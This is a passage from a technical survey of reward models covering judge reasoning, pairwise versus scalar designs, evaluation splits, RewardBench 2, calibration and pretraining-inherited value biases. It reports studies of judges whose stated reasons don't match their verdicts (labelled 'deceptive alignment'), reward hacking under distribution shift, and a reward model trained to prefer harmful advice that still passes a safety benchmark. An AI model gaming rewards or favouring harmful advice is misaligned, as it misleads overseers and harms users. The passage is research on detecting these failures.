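Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-5 split the reasons written by HelpSteer3's annotators into concrete points. Each judge then listed five reasons, and another language model calculated the share of the annotators' points that these matched. In one example, a user wanted adverts for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The annotator preferred the second of two sets, partly because the first left out the product's name and ran over 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set, but its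 reasons were that the set was labelled "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and separated the options clearly. These matched none of the annotator's four points. The stronger o3 checked the lengths, noticed the missing name and matched three.

Across the benchmark, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40%. Training a judge on verdicts alone cut its match rate from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on a separate set of creative writing. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

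Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model behaving well in training for the sake of a hidden goal. The behaviour here can be explained without a hidden goal. A verdict has only two possible values, so a judge that relies on headings and emoji will often be right, and checking a character count takes more work. To correct this, the team multiplied the reward for the verdict by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched the annotator's. This raised the match rate to 37.2% on HelpSteer3 and 25.3% on creative writing.

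A judge may spot a real flaw that the annotator missed, so matching the annotator's reasons isn't quite the same as judging well. The reasons a judge writes may also not be what produced its verdict. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. But the combined reward made verdicts more accurate on two benchmarks whose labels don't depend on anyone's stated reasons, which suggests that it improved the judging as well as the explanations.

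### Written verdicts against scalar scores

The two benchmarks also allow a comparison with scalar heads. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and whether style biases its scores, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The table's figures come from Wang and colleagues, except the rows for Skywork-Reward-V2 and DeepSeek-GRM, which come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026). Both sources give the same JudgeBench scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but their RM-Bench scores for Claude differ by 13.5 points, so RM-Bench comparisons across the two sources are only rough.

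| Reward model | Type | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 70.1 | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Generative | 72.4 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | Generative | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | Generative | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on verdicts and reasons | Generative | 87.1 | 82.0 |

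Generative judges look much better than the older Skywork model. The newer Skywork model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, roughly matches a larger judge trained on verdicts. It needs only one pass through the network, while the judge has to write an explanation. Judges trained on reasons still do better than the newer Skywork model, especially on JudgeBench.

Studies that try to isolate the effect of design disagree about whether generative or scalar reward models are better at small sizes. *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds on the same data from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the generative one ranked responses much better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that scalar models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but that generative models improved a great deal between 7 and 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion.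 Generative models, which write out their verdicts, therefore seem to benefit more from size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that the most accurate judge need not be the best one to train a policy against, so accuracy doesn't settle which design to use.

### Comparing two responses directly

A judge that reads both responses at once can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no scalar head can do. It judges each pair separately, so it doesn't have to place the three responses on a common scale.

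This freedom requires more computation. Ranking 16 responses takes 16 scores from a scalar model but 120 comparisons from a pairwise one. The order of the responses also matters, because the second response's hidden states can reflect the first but not the other way round. Developers shuffle the order during training, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verdicts still depend heavily on it.

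Their alternative processes each response separately, as a scalar model does, but outputs a short vector instead of one number. In the simplest case response i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the preference score for i over j is

$$s(i,j)=a_ib_j-b_ia_j$$

The probability of preferring i is σ(s). Swapping the responses flips the sign of s, so their order doesn't affect the prediction. If b is 1 for every response, the score becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If b can vary, cycles become possible. For example, three responses can be represented by vectors of equal length pointing 120° apart. The score for each over the next is the squared length times the sine of 120°, which is 0.87. With a squared length of 0.8, every score in the cycle is 0.69 and every probability is two thirds. This reproduces the two-thirds cycle that no three scalar scores can fit. Vectors with more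 components, built from several such pairs of numbers, can represent any pattern of preferences between responses.

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with cyclic preferences, such as favouring honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness and helpfulness over honesty. Their model reached 100% accuracy on all four, while Bradley–Terry models reached between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar model could reach at most about 67%, because any fixed ranking of three responses gets at most two of a cycle's three comparisons right. The test pairs were not used in training but came from the same dataset, so the result mainly shows what the model can represent.

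On RewardBench, a general benchmark, the vectors raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The two higher scores are for whichever of four vector lengths did best on RewardBench itself. It isn't clear that cycles have anything to do with these gains, and the extra outputs may simply have helped the smaller model.

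Giving up the single scale also has a statistical cost. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, published in October, work through a toy case with K responses to one prompt and n labels for every pair. They assume that a single scale really exists, with the probability of preferring i to j equal to ½ + r_i − r_j. An unrestricted pairwise method estimates each probability from that pair's n labels alone. A scalar method estimates each response's score from all K − 1 comparisons that involve it, so a label for A against B also helps to predict A against C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error of each method is no more than

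$$\text{pairwise: }\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{scalar: }\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}$$

The pairwise bound is larger by a factor of order √K. With 16 responses, 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, it is 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the scalar model. These are upper bounds, not measured errors, and the pairwise method in the example shares nothing between pairs, whereas a neural network shares nearly all its weights. The argument also assumes that a scalar model can represent the true preferences. If they are cyclic, the scalar model stays wrong however many labels it gets. Most preference datasets have few labels per prompt and, if the controversy ratings for Skywork's data are typical, only a minority of seriously contested pairs. For such datasets, the scalar model's rigidity probably helps more than it hurts.

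### Separate scores for separate qualities

Some datasets contain ratings instead of choices. In HelpSteer2, for instance, people scored each response for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness, coherence and verbosity. A multi-attribute reward model has one linear head per quality, each applied to the same hidden state, and training minimises the squared difference between each head's output and the corresponding rating. Adding 5 to every score the model gives for a prompt changes this loss but not the Bradley–Terry loss, so ratings determine the prompt offset that comparisons leave undetermined.

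A developer who needs a single score has to combine the ratings, either by averaging them or by using a small gating network that weights them according to the prompt. ArmoRM, a well-known model of this kind, learned 19 attributes from about 570,000 rated examples pooled from several datasets, most of which cover only a few of the attributes. Wang, He and colleagues trained a different head on the same ratings. It draws many possible sets of ratings for a response and averages them. Its average score across their benchmarks was 66.2, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM.

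Good ratings are scarcer than comparisons, and models trained only on ratings tend to be less accurate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore put both kinds of head on one transformer and added the two losses together in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). The comparisons and the ratings needn't cover the same prompts or responses, because both shape the same hidden states.

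Training the pairwise and attribute heads together improved both. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2's 20,000 ratings, the pairwise head's RewardBench average rose from 64.2 to 71.0. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the same data, the average of the attribute heads rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. The jointly trained models were trained on more data than either baseline, which may explain some of the gain.

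To test the reward models under distribution shift, Zhang and colleagues trained them on Skywork's comparisons, then used them on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, both for best-of-n and for training a policy. With the Gemma model, earlier methods failed in at least one of the two uses: their scores rose while those from a separate "gold" reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, fell. Averaging two separately trained models, one for comparisons and one for ratings, helped in policy training but did worse than the plain pairwise model in best-of-n, which they attribute to the weaker ratings model. With joint training, the gold score rose in both uses, even when they ignored the attribute heads and used only the pairwise score. So the ratings seem to have helped by changing the hidden states, and a developer can discard the extra heads after training.

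With the larger Mistral model, the plain pairwise baseline showed no clear reward hacking on the new prompts either, although joint training still did better. The gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback, the source of the test prompts, so these runs measure agreement with another reward model on prompts from a source it was trained on. Human readers did not check the results.

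## Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons

Pair accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. A pair counts as correct whether the gap between the scores is 0.01 or 10. Random guessing gets 50% on average. Researchers measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning comparisons kept out of training, because a network with billions of weights can memorise the pairs it trained on. Whether the result carries over to new prompts depends on which comparisons they held out.

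### Four ways to split the data

The easiest method is to shuffle all the pairs and set aside a tenth of them for testing. Suppose an annotator ranked four responses to the tablecloth prompt from A (best) to D (worst), which gives six pairs. If the pair A and C is in the test set, the chance that the other five are too is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the model has almost certainly trained on some of them. If A beat B and B beat C in training, the model can get the test pair right just by having memorised a high score for A and a low one for C.

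Splitting by prompt prevents this by putting all of a prompt's pairs on the same side. Copies of a prompt can still end up on both sides, because dataset builders often reuse each other's prompts. Agnihotri and Kapoor (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They removed every training problem whose text matched a test problem. Eight of their 500 test problems still appeared in a separate set of labelled answers that they had used to adjust the judge's probabilities, so they also reported results without those eight.

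Splitting comparisons by prompt usually leaves the same annotators in both the training and test sets. If one prolific annotator dislikes headings, a model can score higher on the test set by learning to penalise headings, even though other people may not mind them. Splitting by annotator prevents this by keeping each annotator's comparisons in only one set.

The models that wrote the responses can cause a similar leak. When Puri and Prakash trained reward models to prefer harmful advice, they used DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 to write the test pairs, so recognising DeepSeek's style would not have helped a reward model on the test. They also generated the sound and harmful responses in separate passes, since a model writing both at once might make them contrast in style.

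Holding out a whole source dataset usually changes the prompts, annotators, instructions and response writers at once. This comes closest to real use, but you can't tell from a drop in accuracy which change caused it. The split can also affect which design looks better, as it did when Lin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models.

### OpenAI's test on held-out labellers

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT includes an early test of whether reward models can predict the choices of labellers who contributed no training data. The team divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating which group was held out. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of held-out labellers with 69.6% accuracy.

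A drop of less than three points suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared. But these labellers had all passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the models generalised to new members of one workforce, which is much easier than generalising to the public.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

An accuracy of 72% looks poor for a choice between two options, but no model could have reached 100% on these labels. Suppose each label matches the majority view among annotators 80% of the time, and a reward model matches that view 90% of the time, with independent errors. The model agrees with the label when both match the majority or both miss it:

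$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$$

If each label has an 80% chance of matching the majority view, a reward model that always predicts the majority view would score only 80% on average. Matching the majority on one more pair in a hundred raises measured accuracy by an average of 0.6 points, so noisy labels also make the differences in accuracy between reward models look smaller than they are.

The errors may not be independent, though. Suppose the annotators and the model both sometimes wrongly favour long responses, and the 10% of pairs that the model gets wrong all lie among the 20% whose labels contradict the majority view. Measured accuracy is then 80% + 10% = 90%, although the model is no better than before. Testing on more data with the same bias won't reveal the problem.

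Annotators usually agree with each other between 70% and 80% of the time. Agreement was 72.6% among InstructGPT's labellers and 77.3% in a separate group that had produced none of the training data. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *InfAlign* that earlier studies of HH-RLHF and of Reddit summaries often found agreement below 77%. Their large reward model matched the human labels on these tasks 76.4% to 77.7% of the time.

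A reward model can agree with an annotator more often than another annotator does, even if its judgement is no better than that of people in general. If two annotators each choose the majority label 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree with each other 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A model that always predicts the majority label agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

The rate at which labellers agree gives a range for the ceiling, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. If InstructGPT's labellers were equally unsure about every pair, their 72.6% agreement would imply a ceiling of 83.6%. If they were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the ceiling would be 72.6%, because no model can predict random choices. The 72.4% accuracy of OpenAI's reward model could therefore be almost at the ceiling or about 11 points below it. Finding out would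 take several labels for each pair.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and its size limits how precisely it can measure accuracy. For accuracy p on n independent pairs, the 95% interval is about

$$\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 75% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, this is ±2.7 points. Halving it takes four times as many pairs.

If a second model scores 77% on a different 1,000 pairs, the difference of 2 points has an interval of ±3.7 points, so the second model may be no better. Testing both models on the same pairs is more precise, because only pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 100 such pairs and the second model is right on 60, the difference is still 2 points, but the interval shrinks to ±2.0 points.

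Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent, because a model that handles a prompt badly may get many of that prompt's pairs wrong. The true interval is therefore wider than the one the formula gives. At 36 pairs per prompt, as in InstructGPT's longest rankings, 1,000 pairs come from only 28 prompts. If the correlation between results on the same prompt is 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 35 × 0.1 = 4.5, and the interval widens from ±2.7 to ±5.7.

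### How RewardBench 2 works

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released the first RewardBench in 2024, and it became the most widely used public test of reward models. It contains pairs of responses and reuses material from existing evaluations of language models. In 2025, Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2, which has 1,865 prompts. In all but one subset, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. A reward model gets the prompt right only if it scores the correct response highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

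| Subset | Prompts | What makes a response correct | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Two language-model judges that agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, plus a manual check |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the right answer | A majority vote among responses, plus a manual check |
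| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that a model should decline | GPT-4o with written rubrics, plus a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked | The way the team generated the responses |
| Ties | 102 | It is any of several right answers | A manual check |

In one Factuality item, about the difference between Test and one-day cricket, a rejected response includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. For Focus, a language model slightly rewrites the prompt, and the rejected responses are answers to the rewritten version. For example, one prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a rejected response describes the bombings' environmental effects.

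About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests that people typed to chatbots. The team checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations of language models, which keeps the benchmark separate from the tests that developers later use to judge their policies. The check doesn't rule out overlap with the reward models' training data, and the safety prompts came from a dataset that was already public.

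Ties tests whether a reward model has strong preferences between equally good answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct colour should score above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If red scores 5.1, green 4.6, violet 4.0 and brown 2.5, the gap is 1.5 and the spread 1.1, so the model passes. If the spread were larger than the gap, training would push a policy towards always answering "red" more strongly than it pushed the policy away from "brown".

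The overall score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

### Why scores fell, and who leads

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version, partly because they must pick the correct response from four instead of two. A model that ranks the correct response above any given incorrect one 90% of the time gets all three comparisons right 0.9³ = 73% of the time, if its errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, since a correct response with an unusually low score loses all three comparisons, so the format should lower accuracy by somewhat less than 17 points.

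The material is also harder, particularly the new subset on precise instructions. Malik and colleagues also suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark. Scores on the two versions matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own models, which were not tuned to either version.

These were some of the leading scores in mid-2025:

| Reward model | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Ties | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
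|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 81.2 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 87.2 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 72.9 | 79.9 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, as judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 86.2 |

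The top average has an interval of about ±2.1 points if we treat Ties as ordinary accuracy, so the order of the top two models is uncertain. The same model's score on precise instructions has a wider interval of ±7.3 points because it is based on only 160 prompts.

In June 2026, *Skill-RM* still listed the Skywork Llama model at 84.1, ahead of a rubric-based judge built on Qwen3-32B at 82.3. But 84.1 may not be the highest score possible in late 2026, since the general-purpose judges in the mid-2025 table are several generations old.

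Evan Frick and colleagues released another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), in 2024. One part contains people's votes between responses on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other contains correct and incorrect responses to questions from five existing benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, knowledge, science and instruction following. The votes reflect what users like, including any preference for style. The correctness labels are more objective, but developers may already have tuned their models on the questions.

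Across 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on PPE's correctness part and at 0.89 with scores on its human-vote part. The team chose these models to vary widely in quality, which makes high correlations easier to get. These correlations therefore don't show that the benchmarks would rank two strong models in the same order.

### Surface cues in RewardBench 2

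In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench 2 for superficial features that predict the right answer. They had GPT-4o propose patterns as short programs that return true or false for a text, such as one that checks whether it has more than 300 words. GPT-4o didn't see which responses were correct. They kept a pattern only if it was significantly associated with a response being chosen or rejected, after correcting for the number of patterns tried, and if the association also held on a separate 30% of the data.

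Each association was measured with an odds ratio, the odds of an outcome when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Subset | Pattern | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, with a prompt about personal information | Chosen | 161 |
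| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Mathematics | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 |

None of the 95 patterns tried on precise instructions passed.

The Focus result is the most worrying, because a reward model could do well on this subset by preferring short responses, without checking whether they answer the question. Of the responses with more than 300 words, 82% are rejected. Together with the odds ratio, this implies that about 58% of the shorter responses are correct, compared with 25% of all responses.

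The Safety cues are harder to interpret. The correct response in this subset is a refusal, and people who refuse tend to apologise, so the apology is part of the behaviour being tested. But every item contains one refusal and three responses that comply, so a reward model that always prefers refusals would score very well. Some other patterns are probably not shortcuts. In Ties, the names of Harry Potter houses predict the chosen response with an odds ratio of 3.6, presumably because one question asks for a house.

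Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model uses these cues, and a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model relies on a cue. In their other experiments, on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the cue with the highest odds ratio among their final ten, 10.01, had no reliable effect on either classifier they tested. The audit shows that a model can score highly on some subsets without good judgement, but not that the leading models did so.

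Puri and Prakash show more clearly that a reward model can score well despite a serious fault. After they trained the Skywork Llama model to prefer harmful financial or medical advice, it preferred harmful advice in at least 86% of test pairs from other fields. Yet its RewardBench 2 average fell only from 83.8 to 79.0 with the financial data and to 78.5 with the medical data, both above the unmodified Skywork Qwen model's 77.9. Its Safety score fell only from 96.3 to 89.8 and 85.3, respectively. RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether a model can tell a refusal from a compliant answer, which is a different task from telling good advice from bad.

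### Whether the probabilities are right

Pair accuracy ignores how confident a reward model is. A preference predictor is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people actually prefer the response. Among all pairs for which it gives the first response a 70% chance, people should prefer that response 70% of the time. In symbols, with p̂ as the predicted probability,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid \hat p=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

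Doubling every score leaves pair accuracy unchanged but makes every prediction more confident, so a model can be accurate and badly calibrated.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, as *RewardUQ* (2026) notes. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and how often the predicted outcome occurred, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 600 pairs and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident on another 400 and gets 60% right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. *RewardUQ* counts each pair in both orders. If the chosen response always came first, the correct answer would always be "first", and a model would look calibrated only if it were completely certain of that every time.

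A model that answers 50% for every pair has no calibration error on such a test, but its predictions are useless. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore rely mainly on measures that also depend on how informative the predictions are, such as the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A prediction of 95% scores 0.0025 when right and 0.90 when wrong, while 50% always scores 0.25.

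More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found a strong but imperfect correlation between the two on a popular benchmark. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), an untuned Qwen 2.5 32B judge had a calibration error of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6% on the first RewardBench, while the best trained version had an error of 5.2% and an accuracy of 90.9%. These calibration errors are for rating single responses as bad, normal or good, so they aren't directly comparable with those for pairs.

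A model can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on particular kinds of prompt. Suppose it is 70% confident on equal numbers of coding and poetry pairs, and gets 90% of the coding pairs right but only 50% of the poetry pairs. Its average accuracy is 70%, so the overall calibration error is zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant can correct overconfidence across the board, but it can't fix this, because the coding pairs need larger score gaps and the poetry pairs need smaller ones.

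Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted the probabilities from their judge of mathematical answers by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. While the judge was being used to train a policy on a broad set of problems, its calibration error was 0.074, about half that of a judge that used the same underlying language model but took its scores from the probabilities of answer letters. On problems the policy usually failed, however, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were.

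Balashankar and colleagues also describe reward models as miscalibrated across prompts, but by their definition a calibrated score equals the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that a response beats. A score of 0.9 would mean the response is better than 90% of them. They scored 100 responses to each of ten HH-RLHF prompts, and for most prompts the scores differed substantially from these shares, by amounts that varied with the prompt. This suggests that the same score gap can separate most of the responses to one prompt but only a few of the responses to another. It isn't evidence that the predicted probabilities are wrong, because Bradley–Terry training isn't designed to make scores equal these shares.

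## What comes from pretraining and what is memorised from the comparisons

We can't tell from accuracy alone why a reward model got a pair right. It may score the ice response above the essay on stains because it learned in pretraining what good advice looks like, because it learned a general rule from many other comparisons, or because it trained on that pair and memorised the answer. Memorising one pair helps little with a new prompt. To investigate, some researchers change the base model and keep the comparisons fixed, while others remove some of the comparisons and keep the base model fixed.

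### Scoring every one-word answer

It is feasible to score every one-token response to a prompt, though not every possible response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored these one-token responses with ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on the first RewardBench. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and tried every token in the vocabulary as the response. This exhaustive token search takes about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Every response answers the same prompt, so the prompt offset can't affect the ranking.

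The search finds a reward model's most extreme preferences without anyone having to guess them in advance. The top of the ranking matters most in practice because training pushes a policy towards it.

Two of the ten models came from the same developer, one with a Gemma base and the other with a Llama base. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "LOVE" (4.56) and "felicity" (4.47), and slightly lower scores to "sonder", "wonder" and "HOPE". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest (3.36), followed by "LOVE" (3.25) and "LIFE" (3.20). The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for murder and sexual violence, whereas the Llama-based model's lowest-scoring entries were mostly fragments of computer code, such as ".assertFalse".

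Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In the Llama-based model's ranking, "homosexuals" came second from last. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in unsafe responses that annotators rejected. If so, the models learned this fault from the comparisons rather than from pretraining, but the developers documented their training data too poorly for anyone to be sure.

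The models also tended to score more common words higher, even though a word's frequency has nothing to do with how good an answer it is. This looks more like a leftover from pretraining. Positive words are also more common in English, so the team controlled for each word's emotional tone. The effect then remained in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, in five when it asked for the greatest and in only two when it asked for the best. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the results differed so much between similar prompts.

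### Agency words and communion words

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the contrast between "freedom" and "love", seen in only two models, reflects a general difference between base models. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups: agency words (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), which concern an individual's goals, and communion words (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"), which concern relationships with other people.

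The team scored these words with ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, using 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half used every combination of three adjectives (such as "greatest"), three phrases (such as "of all time") and three ways of asking for a single word.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Among each model's ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, since they also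 had more communion words than agency words at the top.

The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models then ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. The reversal suggests that the scores depend on the question, since a model that gave certain words higher scores regardless would favour the same words for both kinds of prompt.

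A second dictionary, which covers moral concepts, gave less clear results. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever family favoured the words for the best thing also favoured them for the worst, so those differences may have more to do with the words than with values.

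### The same leaning before any preference training

If reward models inherit this leaning, the language models they are built on should already have it. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher, and the pattern again reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing. This held for both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

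They also compared the two models across the whole vocabulary by computing an implicit reward, with Llama in the place of the tuned model and Gemma in the place of the frozen copy. The raw log ratio is dominated by junk, because a token that neither model would ever write can still be a thousand times likelier under one of them. The team therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability:

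$$\text{score}=\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p)$$

where p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5, the score is 0.3 × 1.61 = 0.48. If the probabilities are one in a trillion and one in a billion, the log ratio is much larger, at 6.9, but the score is practically zero.

For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom", at 0.50. The lowest was a piece of formatting, and "Love" was second lowest, at −0.39. When the comparison was repeated with all 21 combinations of three Gemma 2 models and seven Llama 3 models, "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size. A larger base model therefore doesn't seem to remove the difference, although this test used only one prompt.

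### How many comparisons it takes to narrow the gap

The ten public reward models differ in their developers, training data and sizes as well as their base models, which makes the effect of the base model hard to isolate. In the earlier study of the same models, base model was associated with how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens, but their positions on RewardBench accounted for most of that association when added to the regression.

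Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same comparisons, Bradley–Terry loss and settings for both, including two epochs of low-rank adaptation at rank 32. In one pair of runs, they used about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork and repeated the token search after every 1,000 updates.

The gap between the two models was widest at the first check, after about 16,000 comparisons. It narrowed over the next few checks, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. The words that moved most brought the two models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy".

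The team then varied the amount of data, using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. More pairs left a smaller gap at the end of training, and it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of the difference. The choice of source dataset had little effect.

That figure doesn't carry over to other base models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did. Training on the Skywork data didn't bring it closer to the others and may have moved it further away, and a gap remained even with 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one from each of the original families, still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. But their developer had added a loss term to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and this could also preserve the base model's leanings.

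These runs are good evidence that the base model affects the scores, since nothing else of substance differed between them. They are weaker evidence of how long the effect lasts in a large production model, because low-rank adaptation changes only a small part of what the network can do, and Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on about 245 times as many pairs as the largest of these runs. The team also did not find out how the leaning gets into the scores, though it must persist in the hidden states, since the scalar head is new.

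Training after pretraining can also change a model's values considerably. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of the language model Olmo 3 7B, ranked 265 values at each stage of the model's training. The largest changes came during instruction tuning, when values related to safety rose, and DPO, when they fell. Olmo is a policy, not a reward model with a scalar head, but the result is a reason not to assume that everything in a finished model comes from pretraining.

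### The limits of one-word answers

A one-word answer is unlike the paragraphs a reward model learned from, so a high score for "freedom" doesn't imply that the model would favour an essay that recommends independence over one that recommends asking friends for help. Most of the tokens in the search are not answers, and the search leaves out any word that the tokeniser splits into pieces. Different base models also split words differently, so comparisons between families have to use the vocabulary they share.

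In their 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues searched for longer high-scoring responses by repeatedly swapping tokens. One response to "What is the best thing ever?" contained the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68, about twice the highest score the same model gave any single word. The high-scoring strings had similar themes to the best single words, but many were ungrammatical. The reward model would score such strings highly if a policy wrote them, but a policy that has to stay close to a normal language model might not write them.

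The later paper predicts that the difference between agency and communion will carry over to chatbots trained on these scores. This is plausible because the difference appears among the top ten tokens, but it is untested, since neither study trained a policy against the reward models.

### Measuring memorisation by leaving pairs out

High accuracy on a training pair isn't evidence of memorisation, because the model might have got the pair right anyway. Counterfactual memorisation compares models that trained on an example with models that didn't. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it for a document as the expected performance of the models that trained on it minus the expected performance of the others. For a preference pair, performance can be accuracy or, more finely, the probability p that the reward model gives to the annotator's choice:

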